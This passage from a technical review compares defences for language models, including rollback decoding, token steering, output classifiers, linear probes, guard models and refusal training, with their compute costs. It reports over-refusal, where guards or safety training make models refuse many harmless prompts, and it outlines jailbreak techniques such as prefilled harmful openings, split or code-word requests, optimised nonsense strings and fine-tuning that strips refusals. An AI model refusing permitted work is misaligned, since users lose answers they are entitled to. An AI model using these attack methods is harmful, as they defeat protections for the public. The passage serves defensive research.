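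Even with this assumption, the theorem doesn't hold in general. Suppose the target model begins with claim A or claim B equally often, and both pass. The second claim passes 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. Discarding every answer that contains a rejected claim would leave 5 of every 50 answers that begin with A and 45 of every 50 that begin with B, so 10% of the remaining answers would begin with A. C-SafeGen goes back only one claim. After choosing A, it keeps rewriting the second claim until one passes, so half of its answers still begin with A.

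*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes this distortion for single tokens. In its example, a model that isn't allowed to use words longer than five letters can write "fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then has no good way to continue. In C-SafeGen, an opening that passes the check but has almost no safe continuation would lead to a long, possibly endless, series of rewrites. The certified limit on risk doesn't depend on this theorem, because it comes from measuring the answers the system actually produces.

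### How C-SafeGen performed

Kang and colleagues tested two Llama models on harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, adding strings of nonsense characters optimised to jailbreak each model. The guard models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, have 8 and 9 billion parameters, about as many as the smaller of the two models tested. Every setting certified for an average risk of 10% stayed below that level in the tests. Raising the threshold made the risk lower and less variable, and C-SafeGen had the lowest risk of the methods compared, including SafeDecoding.

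This last result is almost guaranteed, because C-SafeGen rewrites text until the guard model classifies it as safe, and a guard model also measures the risk. A comparison with choosing the safest of ten complete answers is more informative, because that method also selects text by its safety score. It took more than 40 seconds per answer and left a higher risk. C-SafeGen took about 7 seconds, or less than 5 when the guard model reused its work on claims it had already classified as safe.

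The experiments measure neither helpfulness nor over-refusal, so a target model that refused every prompt would get an excellent certificate.

### Rollback compared with steering every token

If the guard never flags an answer, the target model's text is left unchanged. Controlled Decoding, in contrast, can shift probabilities throughout a harmless answer, and the value filter changed many safe answers at the settings where it helped most. CARE also keeps checking until the answer ends, except in its single-rollback variant, whereas SecDecoding's steering fades after a few dozen tokens.

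Rollback is also easier to add to an existing model. The guard model needs only text, so it can come from any model family. Rewriting with a self-criticism doesn't require the target model's logits, although the program must be able to continue a partly written answer. Going back to a saved point can use computing time better than starting again. In tests on computer code, *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026) found that a rollback system did better than restarts with the same budget, though the system also gave the model feedback on its errors.

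CARE's guard model can flag harm only after it appears in the text, whereas a value function can give a low score to a harmless opening that is likely to lead to harm. If the guard model misses the harm, CARE does not intervene. In SecDecoding, the small models affect the token choice wherever their predictions differ, without first having to classify the answer as safe or harmful.

A longer buffer gives the guard model more time to react but makes the reader wait longer. NVIDIA's *output rail streaming*, the documentation for a toolkit that checks answers as they appear, gives an example with chunks of 200 tokens, or 4 seconds of text at 50 tokens per second. Each check also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, to catch harmful text that spans two chunks.

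A 40-token rollback can be too short. In ordinary answers, Zhao and colleagues' guard model placed its first flag in the same sentence as human annotators 86% of the time. In answers with written reasoning, it detected the harm within 128 tokens in only about two-thirds of cases. If the flag comes more than 40 tokens after the harm begins, the rollback leaves the start of the harmful passage in place, and the target model continues from it.

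## The alternatives: output classifiers and refusal training

When CARE's guard model flags a passage, the target model rewrites it. An output classifier uses the same kind of flag to end the answer, and refusal training is meant to keep the model from writing such passages at all. Both alternatives have improved a lot since 2024, so steering should be compared with their current versions.

### Turning written rules into a classifier

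Anthropic trains its guard models from a *constitution*, a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives example rules for chemical weapons, which allow explanations of high-school chemistry but block help with purifying restricted chemicals. To produce training data, a language model without safety training writes requests for each rule, followed by harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then translate and reword these conversations, wrap some in known jailbreaks, and have a model invent new attacks. They also add ordinary harmless conversations to limit false alarms. To cover a new danger, they edit the rules and generate new data.

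One classifier screens the request. As the model writes its answer, a second classifier estimates at every token the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the program stops the answer once this estimate exceeds a threshold. During training, each prefix gets the label of the whole answer, which is also how CD-FUDGE trains its prefix scorer. The two methods differ mainly in how they use the score. At an estimated risk of 30%, Controlled Decoding would favour safer tokens, while a classifier with a threshold of 50% would let the answer continue unchanged.

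The program can't undo a stop, so training gradually shifts from using the score at each token to using the highest score so far. If three tokens score 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the answer ends at the second token, so the low third score has no effect.

The two main results in the paper's abstract come from different versions of the system. The first version was a prototype for human testing. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that works on nearly all such questions. None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable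 product.

The later version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. It refused ordinary traffic 0.38 percentage points more often than the unprotected model, or about 19 more refusals in 5,000 conversations, and used 23.7% more compute. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. No human testers attacked this version, so the result from the 4,720 hours of human testing doesn't apply to it.

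Sharma and colleagues also compared classifiers with refusal training on a sample of prompts from the human testing. A model without any safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, probably a low figure because the testers had reworded their questions so much. Refusal training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The testers had written these prompts for a model with refusal training, so the sample is hard for that defence, but a determined attacker would send the same kind of prompt.

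### A probe inside the target model

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two ways around this design. Attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or had the model answer in code words that look innocent without the request. Such attacks also make the target model less capable. Its accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. Anthropic responded with an *exchange classifier*, which judges the answer together with the request but takes 50% more compute to run.

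A lightweight first stage reduces computation by checking every exchange and passing only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage then leads to a little more computation instead of a refusal. In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, which multiplies the numbers in the target model's hidden states by learned weights and adds up the results. This takes about 377,000 operations per token for a target model with 27 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters. In a trial, the probe passed 5.5% of a month of real traffic to the second stage.

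The table compares the four designs. A "serious hole" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Added computing (old design = 100) | Serious holes found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
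| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is the clearest result. If the old design adds roughly 24% to the computing needed, as Sharma and colleagues measured for a similar system, the new one adds about 1%.

The gain in robustness is less certain. At the old design's rate, testers would have found 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding at most one. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in more than 1,700 hours of testing. The paid testers found none for the previous version either, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

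Cunningham and colleagues stress that refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. They also measured a refusal rate of 0.073% for the old design with new thresholds, so most of the fall came from resetting the thresholds rather than from the probe.

### Why a good stopping score is a poor steering score

Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. If every prefix is given the label of the whole answer, the classifier learns to score the shared paragraph at 0.5. That score is right for steering, because a value function is supposed to give early warning, but a classifier that stops answers at 0.5 would wrongly stop the harmless one too.

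Cunningham and colleagues therefore changed the probe's training to give the most weight to the tokens it scores as most likely to be harmful. This lets the probe score the shared paragraph as harmless without penalty. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that a single unusually high score can't end an answer.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a similar choice for the guard model that ran inside CARE. To find the token at which an answer turns harmful, the Qwen team at Alibaba cut the answer after each token and had several models finish it. A token counted as unsafe if it passed two tests:

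1. At least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or borderline.
2. A large model that saw only the text so far also judged it unsafe.

The first test estimates something close to a value function, but the second removes its ability to anticipate harm. After "The easiest items to take are", nearly every continuation might help a thief, but the text contains no tips yet, so the guard model learns not to flag it yet. A developer who steers with an existing streaming classifier should therefore expect late warnings. Late warnings suit CARE, which deletes text after the harm has appeared, better than they suit Controlled Decoding.

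### A weaker model instead of a refusal

A system with an output classifier can hand a flagged request to another model instead of giving a stock refusal. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered instead, and the user got a notice. At launch this happened in less than 5% of sessions.

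Anthropic had set the classifiers cautiously, so they sent most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to the weaker model. Fortune (2026) reports that users had complained earlier about filters blocking harmless requests, and that Anthropic acknowledged the new safeguards might do the same at first. An outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test.

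Switching to a weaker model makes a false alarm much less harmful. A biology student gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none, so the developer can flag more requests. This reduces steering's advantage over a classifier that can only withhold an answer. But switching works only where the danger comes from the stronger model's extra ability. A weaker model can also explain how to shoplift, so switching wouldn't help with that request unless the second model also refused.

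### Open guard models: Qwen3Guard and Shieldstral

Developers outside the large companies can download a guard model such as Qwen3Guard, which comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and covers 119 languages and dialects. The Qwen team trained the version that judges complete texts on about 1.19 million labelled prompts and answers, some from people and some synthetic. They paired similarly worded requests, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the guard model wouldn't learn to associate the word "make" with harm. The team got harmful answers from untuned models, because models with refusal training rarely write them.

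Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", to "safe" and "unsafe". It trains a strict and a lenient model by varying the share of safe examples, and gives the label to texts on which the two disagree. Developers can decide whether to treat controversial texts as unsafe. On Aegis, a test set with strict standards, the largest Qwen3Guard model's F1 score (which combines finding harmful prompts with avoiding false alarms) is 91.4 if controversial prompts count as unsafe and 76.0 if they count as safe. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation set, the scores are 68.8 and 81.3, respectively.

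The averages reported for Qwen3Guard use the better of two settings on each test, but a developer can't know in advance which setting that will be. For harmful prompts in English, the largest model's reported average is 90.0. With either setting fixed, it averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of an older competitor. For harmful answers, the choice of setting makes little difference, and Qwen3Guard leads clearly. Even its smallest model averages about 82, compared with 71 for Llama Guard 3, which belongs to the family of classifiers that Chawla and colleagues compared with AlignBeam.

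The token-by-token version scores about two points lower on average. It flags an answer only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. A developer could run the ordinary version after every 32 tokens instead, but it would have to process the whole answer so far each time, so its running time would grow much faster with the length of the answer.

Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, from August 2026, presents a 3-billion-parameter guard model with no fixed list of harms. A developer writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, and a softmax over the model's logits for "yes" and "no" gives the score.

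This helps with the shop owner's problem. Given the question "Does this text discuss theft?", the classifier would flag every useful answer about preventing it. Given "Does this text tell the reader how to steal without getting caught?", it might flag only the sentence about defeating security tags. To teach Shieldstral such distinctions, Mistral AI had a language model rewrite safe texts so that they broke one policy but not a very similar one. The company reports that Shieldstral matches or beats open guard models up to seven times its size. It runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

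### One guard model for rollback and for training

A guard model can also provide the reward for training the target model. The Qwen team did this with Qwen3-4B, which they also protected with CARE, and measured safety with the same two judges in both experiments. The starting scores are identical, so the test prompts were presumably the same. This is one of the few direct comparisons between training a model and intervening as it generates text.

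| Use of the guard model | Safe, larger Qwen as judge | Safe, WildGuard as judge | With written reasoning: larger Qwen | With written reasoning: WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 64.7% | 43.8% | 59.0% |
| Rollback with CARE | 85.7% | 95.7% | 72.0% | 88.9% |
| Training for safety alone | 99.7% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Training for safety and helpfulness | 86.5% | 98.1% | 83.4% | 97.4% |

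When trained only for safety, the model learned to refuse almost everything. Without written reasoning, its refusal rate rose from 13% to 97%. The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so if the rate covers the whole set, it refused at least 64% of the harmless ones.

The second form of training added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing. Refusals fell to about 5%, and safety stayed high. Without written reasoning, this model was about as safe as the one with CARE. Training did clearly better when the model wrote out its reasoning, a setting in which the streaming guard model often reacts late. The comparison favours training somewhat, because the training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts. Training also made the model somewhat less capable, and its score on hard science questions with reasoning fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

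### Making refusals deeper

Refusal training can look effective while staying shallow because of how the probability of a harmful answer breaks down:

probability of a harmful answer = probability of its opening × probability of the rest, given that opening

If a model has a 0.001 probability of writing the opening of a harmful answer, and a 0.9 probability of writing the rest once the opening is there, the full answer has a probability of 0.0009 and the model seems safe. If an attacker supplies the opening, the probability that the model completes the answer rises to 0.9.

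Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this by itself. Qi and colleagues explain that it rewards or penalises answers the model has written, and a model that already opens with a refusal hardly ever writes the harmful text that training would need to penalise. Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the models they studied, began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Their remedy is to train on *recovery examples*, in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. For 256 harmful requests, they placed the refusal at the very start half the time and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer otherwise. They also mixed in ordinary requests paired with the model's own earlier answers to preserve its usual behaviour. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 2 7B Chat.

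| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised nonsense characters (GCG, on AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Unusual sampling settings (on HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training helped most against harmful openings, which closely resemble the recovery examples, but nearly a fifth of the GCG attacks still worked. General quality barely changed. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. That test doesn't measure over-refusal, which rose when Wang, Zhu and Cheng applied the same recipe for their comparison with SSD.

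Shallow refusals are also easy to remove by further training. Qi and colleagues raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps with 100 harmful examples. When they penalised changes to the first five tokens of an answer, the rate after a full round of harmful training was 4.6% instead of 88.9%. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could apply this penalty to its customers' training, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

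### Why refusals are easily lost

Even harmless further training can weaken refusals. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the stock phrases models use to refuse. About half of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers to harmful requests begin with "I cannot provide information". The researchers propose that a model learns such a phrase as an isolated habit, with little connection to the request or to the rest of its language.

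To test this, they trained a model to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed sentence that had nothing to do with safety. The model learned both at about the same speed, within roughly 100 steps, and both required similarly large changes to its weights. Training it to explain what was wrong with the particular request required changes about one-eighth as large, because those answers were closer to what the model would write anyway.

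Zhang and colleagues then trained three untuned models on different kinds of refusal, and afterwards on 10,000 harmless instructions. The table shows the share of plain harmful requests that got a harmful answer before and after the training on harmless instructions. The last column shows the results of combining stock refusals with Qi and colleagues' remedy.

| Model | Stock refusals | A tuned model's usual replies | Explanations specific to the request | Stock refusals after a harmful start |
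|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49% → 75% | 47% → 64% | 29% → 59% | 65% → 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% → 87% | 18% → 73% | 11% → 70% | 16% → 85% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42% → 80% | 38% → 69% | 35% → 61% | 77% → 82% |

Models trained on specific explanations did best throughout, but they still answered 59 to 70% of harmful requests at the end. The differences were smaller on a stricter measure, the share of answers that contained usable harmful detail. On Llama 3 8B, before the harmless instructions, that share was 20.8% after training on explanations, 23.5% after training on stock refusals, and 27.5% for an uncensored version.

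Recovery examples helped Mistral at first but made Qwen and Llama much less safe from the start. Zhang and colleagues attribute the slower loss of safety to deeper training, but Llama's rise from 77% to 82% was small mostly because it had little safety left to lose. Qi and colleagues had added their examples to a chat model that already refused reliably. An untuned model may instead learn from the same examples to begin its answers to harmful requests with harmful text.

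Steering keeps the safety behaviour in a separate model, so further training of the target doesn't change it, as the AlignBeam results on medical and financial models illustrate. This helps a company that adapts models for its customers, but it doesn't protect against someone who has the weights and can switch the guard model off.

### Training for safe answers instead of refusals

A refusal is a poor response to the shop owner and only a slightly better one to an honest person whose question sounds suspicious. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argues that OpenAI's earlier training, which taught models to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse outright, works for openly malicious requests but not when the intent is unclear. OpenAI's post about the work, under the same title, gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum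 energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a celebration, doing homework or building explosives.

*Safe-completion* training evaluates the answer rather than the user. The model first learns to reason about the written safety policy. Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer for helpfulness and lowers the reward according to the severity of any harm. Indirect help, such as pointing the user to a safe alternative, also counts. A general explanation of how shops protect their goods could then earn a high reward whether the owner or the would-be thief asked for it, while a method for defeating a particular tag would earn a lower reward in either case.

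According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), GPT-5 with this training was safer on questions with unclear intent than o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. It was also considerably more helpful, and its remaining failures were less severe. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the paper's controlled experiments are better evidence, and their results point in the same direction. OpenAI used the method in the GPT-5 models it released.

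Safe-completion training has the same goal as steering, an answer that stays useful and leaves out the dangerous part, but it needs no second model. It also makes phrase matching less useful, because a partial answer may contain no stock refusal.

### An adapter that switches on by degrees

Ordinary safety training changes the model for every request, including those about cooking or algebra. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a way to change it only as much as each request seems to need. The method leaves the original weights alone and trains a *low-rank adapter*, a pair of small matrices whose product, ΔW, the program can add to a weight matrix W. A small network called the gate takes in the target model's hidden states for the prompt and gives a number g between 0 and 1. The model then answers with

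W + g × ΔW

in place of W. If g is 0.1 for the shop owner's question, the model uses a tenth of the safety change. If it is 0.9 for the thief's request, the model uses nearly all of it.

The adapter trains only on harmful requests paired with safe answers. The gate, which has 664,129 parameters, trains on both harmful and harmless requests. Mistakes count for more in its training when a harmful request is disguised or a harmless one looks like an attack. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

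| Training | HarmBench attack success | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | GSM8K (mathematics) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| All weights | 2.0% | 10.8% | 66.3% | 63.9% |
| Adapter always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| CLEAR | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% | 63.6% |

CLEAR preserved most of the model's mathematical ability and caused fewer refusals of harmless prompts than the other two methods, but it reduced general knowledge as much as they did. But with CLEAR, the smaller Gemma 2 2B refused 9.6% of the harmless prompts, twice as many as the original model and more than with either alternative.

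The gate also separates safe from unsafe prompts less sharply than its design suggests. On four Qwen2.5 models, the average g was only 0.07 to 0.24 higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones, so either safe prompts get a good part of the adapter or unsafe prompts get little of it. Attack success still fell to 2% or less on all four models, and their abilities hardly changed, so the adapter may do less damage to these models than the gate's designers feared.

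CLEAR's program sets the gate's score, g, before the first token and never updates it. If the gate gives a disguised request a low score, the adapter therefore stays mostly off however the answer develops. Shen and colleagues' gate also rates the prompt in advance, but it then monitors the answer for disagreement.

### Who can use which method

The methods differ in the access they require to the target model:

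| Method | To set it up | While the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate output classifier | Labelled text | Text |
| Linear probe | Hidden states | Hidden states |
| Refusal training, safe-completions | Weights | Nothing extra |
| CLEAR | Weights | Weights and hidden states |
| Steering | Often a small guard model to train | Logits or hidden states at every token |

A company that uses someone else's model through an API can download Qwen3Guard or Shieldstral, but it can't copy the probe, the part of Anthropic's system that uses the least compute, because the API doesn't return the internal activations that the probe reads.

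The companies that build the largest models can use all five methods, so lack of access doesn't explain their choices. Anthropic stops answers or hands them to another model, and OpenAI trains for safe answers. The pages by Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral AI and the Qwen team cited here describe no product that steers tokens for safety. The Qwen team's work with CARE was an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues come closest, since they list feeding the classifier's signals directly into the choice of tokens as future work. This is only weak evidence that no such product exists, because companies don't publish everything about their defences. Sharma and colleagues, for example, say they left out some details of their system to keep it secure.

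## What steering costs in computing and in helpfulness

Steering takes extra computing and makes some answers less helpful, which may be part of why companies that could steer their models stop answers or retrain the model instead. The extra computing is easier to estimate than the loss of helpfulness.

### Counting operations

Running a model on one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. If a guard model runs throughout the answer, then

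added computing = guard parameters × passes per token / target parameters

A pair of 1-billion-parameter models, as in SecDecoding, adds about 3% to the compute used by a 70-billion-parameter target. A 3-billion-parameter guard adds about 38% to the compute used by an 8-billion-parameter target. Scoring candidates takes more compute than reading one set of logits, because each candidate needs its own pass through the guard. A 1-billion-parameter guard that scores 20 candidates per token adds about 29% to the compute used by a 70-billion-parameter target.

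The percentage of computing that steering adds depends on how many parameters the target uses for each token, which can be far fewer than its total. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has 122 billion parameters but uses only about 10 billion per token, so the same pair of small models would add 20% to its computing.

A probe on the target's own hidden states takes much less computing. The three-layer network of Einbinder and colleagues has about half a percent of Mistral 7B's parameters. However, it needs the hidden state that the target produces after processing the candidate token, so every rejected candidate also requires a pass through the target. An output classifier with 4 billion parameters adds about 6% to the size of a 70-billion-parameter target.

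The developer does the computing for refusal training in advance. Training a model takes about three times as much computing per token as running it, so training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens would take as much computing as steering about a billion tokens with the pair of small models. A busy service would soon steer more tokens than that, but a company with dozens of specialist models and few users for each might never steer that many.

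### Why the delay can be much longer

By this count, SecDecoding should slow its large target models by 3 or 4%, but without speculative decoding, each token took 1.5 times as long on Qwen2-72B and 3.1 times as long on Llama 3 70B. The estimate was closer for GeDi, which used 46% more operations and took about 60% more time.

One cause of the gap is that the program can't choose a token until it has every model's logits, and no model can start on the next token until the program has chosen this one. If the models run one after another, their times add up. Running them in parallel on separate processors helps, but each token still takes as long as the slowest model needs to run and transfer its results. A small model is also slower than its parameter count suggests, because it has to work through its layers in order. Llama 3.2 1B has about a seventieth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 70B but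 a fifth as many layers (16 versus 80).

An output classifier avoids most of this waiting. It can check one passage while the target writes the next, and if it flags a problem a few tokens late, the program has wasted only those tokens. The reader waits only if the program holds text back until the check is done.

Memory is another cause. Each model keeps a cache of its computations for the conversation so far, and a small model's cache is large relative to its weights. The published dimensions of the two Llama models imply that the 1-billion-parameter model needs a tenth as much cache per token as the 70-billion-parameter one. A steering pair therefore adds 20% to the cache but only 3% to the weights.

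*GAUSS* (2026), which describes a simulator for servers that handle many users, explains that each step re-reads the entire target model to produce one token. Servers process many requests in a batch so that the requests share each read. In measurements from *Tool Waiting and Re-arrival in Compile-Time-Static LLM Serving* (2026), a step took 9.51 milliseconds for one request and 12.40 for eight. *TaxBreak* (2026) points out that the growing cache limits how many requests fit into a batch, so a guard's cache can leave room for fewer users.

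Steering can also split batches. If four of eight requests need steering and the program handles them separately from the other four, the two batches of four take 20.7 milliseconds by the same measurements, excluding the guard's own computation.

When a machine has few other requests, a program can batch 20 candidates for scoring, or write three answers at once, in little more time than one would take, because each read of the large model's weights serves the whole batch. Tests on a single request therefore make such methods look less demanding than they would be on a full server, where the extra work takes capacity from other users.

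The same applies to SSD, which saves time by doing more computation. Suppose the guard drafts three tokens per round for Llama 2 13B and each has a 0.8 probability of passing. The pair then uses about a third more operations per finished token than the target alone, because the target also processes drafts that the program discards. This is worthwhile when the processor has spare capacity, but on a busy server the time saved could shrink or disappear.

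### What AlignBeam's measurements include

Chawla and colleagues measured AlignBeam on a single graphics processor. With one answer, no judge and three mixed steps, it took about twice as long as the target alone and kept about 80% of the safety gain. With three answers and a judge, Llama 3.1 8B took about five times as long (16.9 seconds instead of 3.3). The user would see nothing during that time, because the judge can't choose until all three answers are finished.

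The paper reports time ratios of 4.6 to 6.6 for the version with three answers. It lists a ratio of 6.61 for DeepSeek-Math, but the durations in the same row, 5.6 and 25.8 seconds, give 4.6.

Writing three answers explains most of the delay, but the mixed steps took about 30% of the time. If that share holds for Llama 3.1 8B, its 15 mixed steps (five for each of three answers) took about a third of a second each, while the target alone needs roughly a fiftieth of a second per token. Each mixed step therefore took about 15 times as long, although the operation count predicts an increase of only 38%. The program probably spends much of this time translating tokens or recomputing results that a better implementation would store.

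Another result from the same tests suggests that the set-up is slow. Starting an answer with a fixed refusal took 2.4 to 3.2 times as long as running the plain target, although this method needs no second model and only one answer. Longer answers could explain part of the difference, but if the set-up is slow, the figure of 2 for AlignBeam with one answer may overstate how much steering has to slow the target.

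Chawla and colleagues conclude that AlignBeam's default is about as slow as Llama Guard, which has a slowdown of 3.9 to 6.0 times, and proxy-tuning, which has one of 4.9 to 5.4 times. They ran both of these with three answers as well, which neither method requires, so the figures are a poor guide to the speed of a normal classifier that checks a single answer.

### Checking some of the steps

A program can save time by consulting the guard less often. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this with SafeProbing, which uses a tuned copy of the target model to classify the answer during writing rather than steer it. At randomly chosen steps, the program temporarily adds "Note that this is" to the answer and measures how likely the copy is to continue with "illegal and unethical". If the average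 probability per token rises above about 14%, the program stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal.

The timing of the checks matters a great deal. In one example, an answer about identity theft looked harmless after its introduction, clearly harmful once it began to list tactics, and harmless again when it closed with advice on prevention. On Qwen2.5 7B, a single check at the end stopped 29% of one kind of jailbreak, hardly more than the 27% that failed without any checks, while checking 5% of the steps stopped 93%.

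Writing an answer took 1.12 times as long with checks at 5% of the steps and 1.48 times as long with checks at 20%. Each check therefore took about as long as writing 2.4 tokens. The added phrase has seven words, but the model can process known tokens in a single pass, so counting operations would overstate the delay.

*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba's AAIG group, provides the best measurement of slowdown in a system built for many users. It adds a small classifier to the target's hidden states inside SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. This slowed the whole system by 0.82 to 2.26% on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The version that needs the least computation judges each token separately, while the others keep a running summary of the text for each user. The program can also report a risk score only every few tokens while still updating the summary.

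One program reports a classifier's risk scores alongside the text without changing the token probabilities. Its developers found that the program's timing can matter more than the classifier's size. If the whole batch has to stop while the program collects a score, the delay can be much longer than the classifier's own computation. Steering would need the score before each token choice, so it won't necessarily have the same low overhead.

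Detection was also good, with an F1 score of 0.836 on harmful text prompts, close to Qwen3Guard's. But that score was measured with a 9-billion-parameter target model, not the large model used in the speed test.

Other recent systems also use small additions to the target. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 15.6 million trained parameters, about 0.2% of its main target's 8 billion, to check each token before the reader sees it. *Trust The Typical* (2026) describes a guard built into vLLM, another serving program, with evaluation times below a millisecond, partly because no data has to travel over a network.

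*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (2026) reports that its steering delays the first token by an average of 15 milliseconds across three target models. Readers wouldn't notice that delay, but the figure doesn't include any slowdown later in the answer.

The value filter needs more computing than these systems but less than a full second model. On HH-RLHF, with needless interventions limited to 5%, increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 80 reduced its speed only from 70 to 67 tokens per second. With the limit at 85%, where the filter rejects tokens far more often, the same increase reduced its speed from 49 to 40. In a faster version for vLLM, the limit had little effect on speed, but more candidates still slowed it down.

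### How steering makes answers less helpful

A small guard model is less capable than the large model it steers, so it introduces its own mistakes when it influences words that have nothing to do with safety. This is probably why SSD lowered Llama 2 13B's school mathematics score from 32.3 to 26.5.

A weak guard can also reduce safety. Chawla and colleagues also applied AlignBeam to a Llama 3.1 8B chat model that they had trained further on wealth-management data. The judge accepted 62.9% of this model's answers to WildJailbreak's disguised requests, down from 81.4% without AlignBeam. The target was apparently better at detecting these requests than the 3-billion-parameter guard.

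A guard that refuses too often makes the target do the same, however large or capable the target is. With AlignBeam, Llama 3.1 70B refused 30.2% of the harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts, up from 8.2%. It started with fewer needless refusals than the 8-billion-parameter version and ended up with more. On JBB-Benign, its refusal rate rose from 6% to 27%.

Most answers to ordinary users need no correction, so steering every answer creates many chances to do harm and few to help. In tests by Einbinder and colleagues, the three methods that changed every answer (ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS) made already safe answers less safe, less helpful and less similar to the originals. A careful answer to the shop owner could get worse in all three ways.

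Two models may agree that a request is harmful but prefer different words for refusing it. Wang, Zhu and Cheng suspect this is why 18% of PAIR attacks got past SSD on Vicuna. Safety training also changes a model's style. When they tuned Vicuna directly on recovery examples and ordinary requests, it began to open answers with phrases such as "Of course! I'm happy to help", and its engagement score rose from 3.93 to 4.36. Training on the ordinary requests alone raised it to 4.46. A guard tuned on the same data could introduce these phrases into the target's answers, where they would fit less well.

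These causes need different remedies. A larger guard may reason better but still refuse too often, and a selective trigger can't help if the guard misjudges the request.

### The cases side by side

The table gives one result for each method. "Harmful answers" is the share before and after the defence, and times are relative to the undefended target unless otherwise noted.

| Method | Guard model | Target model | Harmful answers | Helpfulness | Time |
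|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecDecoding | Two models of 1–1.5B | Llama 3 70B, uncensored | 90% → 12% | TruthfulQA 66.2% → 54.4% | 3.1×, or 1.0× with drafting |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.03B probe | Mistral 7B | 16% → 9.5% | Every answer changed | Similar to the value filter |
| Value filter, 45% limit | 0.03B probe | Mistral 7B | 16% → 6.5% | 56% of answers changed | 62 tokens per second |
| InferenceGuard | 0.7B, plus larger scoring models | Alpaca 7B | 70.5% → 9% | Reward 6.2 → 6.8 | 1.1 s → 71 s |
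| SafeDecoding | Tuned copy, 32B | Qwen3-32B | 65% → 32% | Harmless XSTest prompts refused 1% → 20% | Over 1.2× on reasoning problems |
| SSD | 1.1B | Llama 2 13B | 25% → 3% | GSM8K 32.3 → 26.5 | 0.71× |
| AlignBeam, three answers | 3B | Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 51% → 8% | OR-Bench-Hard prompts refused 11% → 22% | 5.1× |
| CARE with self-criticism | 13B | Qwen2.5 7B | 12% → 5% | Quality 56.0, or 58.3 with plain rewriting | 57 wait tokens |
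| SafeProbing (classifier) | Tuned copy, 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 69% → 5% | GSM8K 81% → 81% | 1.48× |

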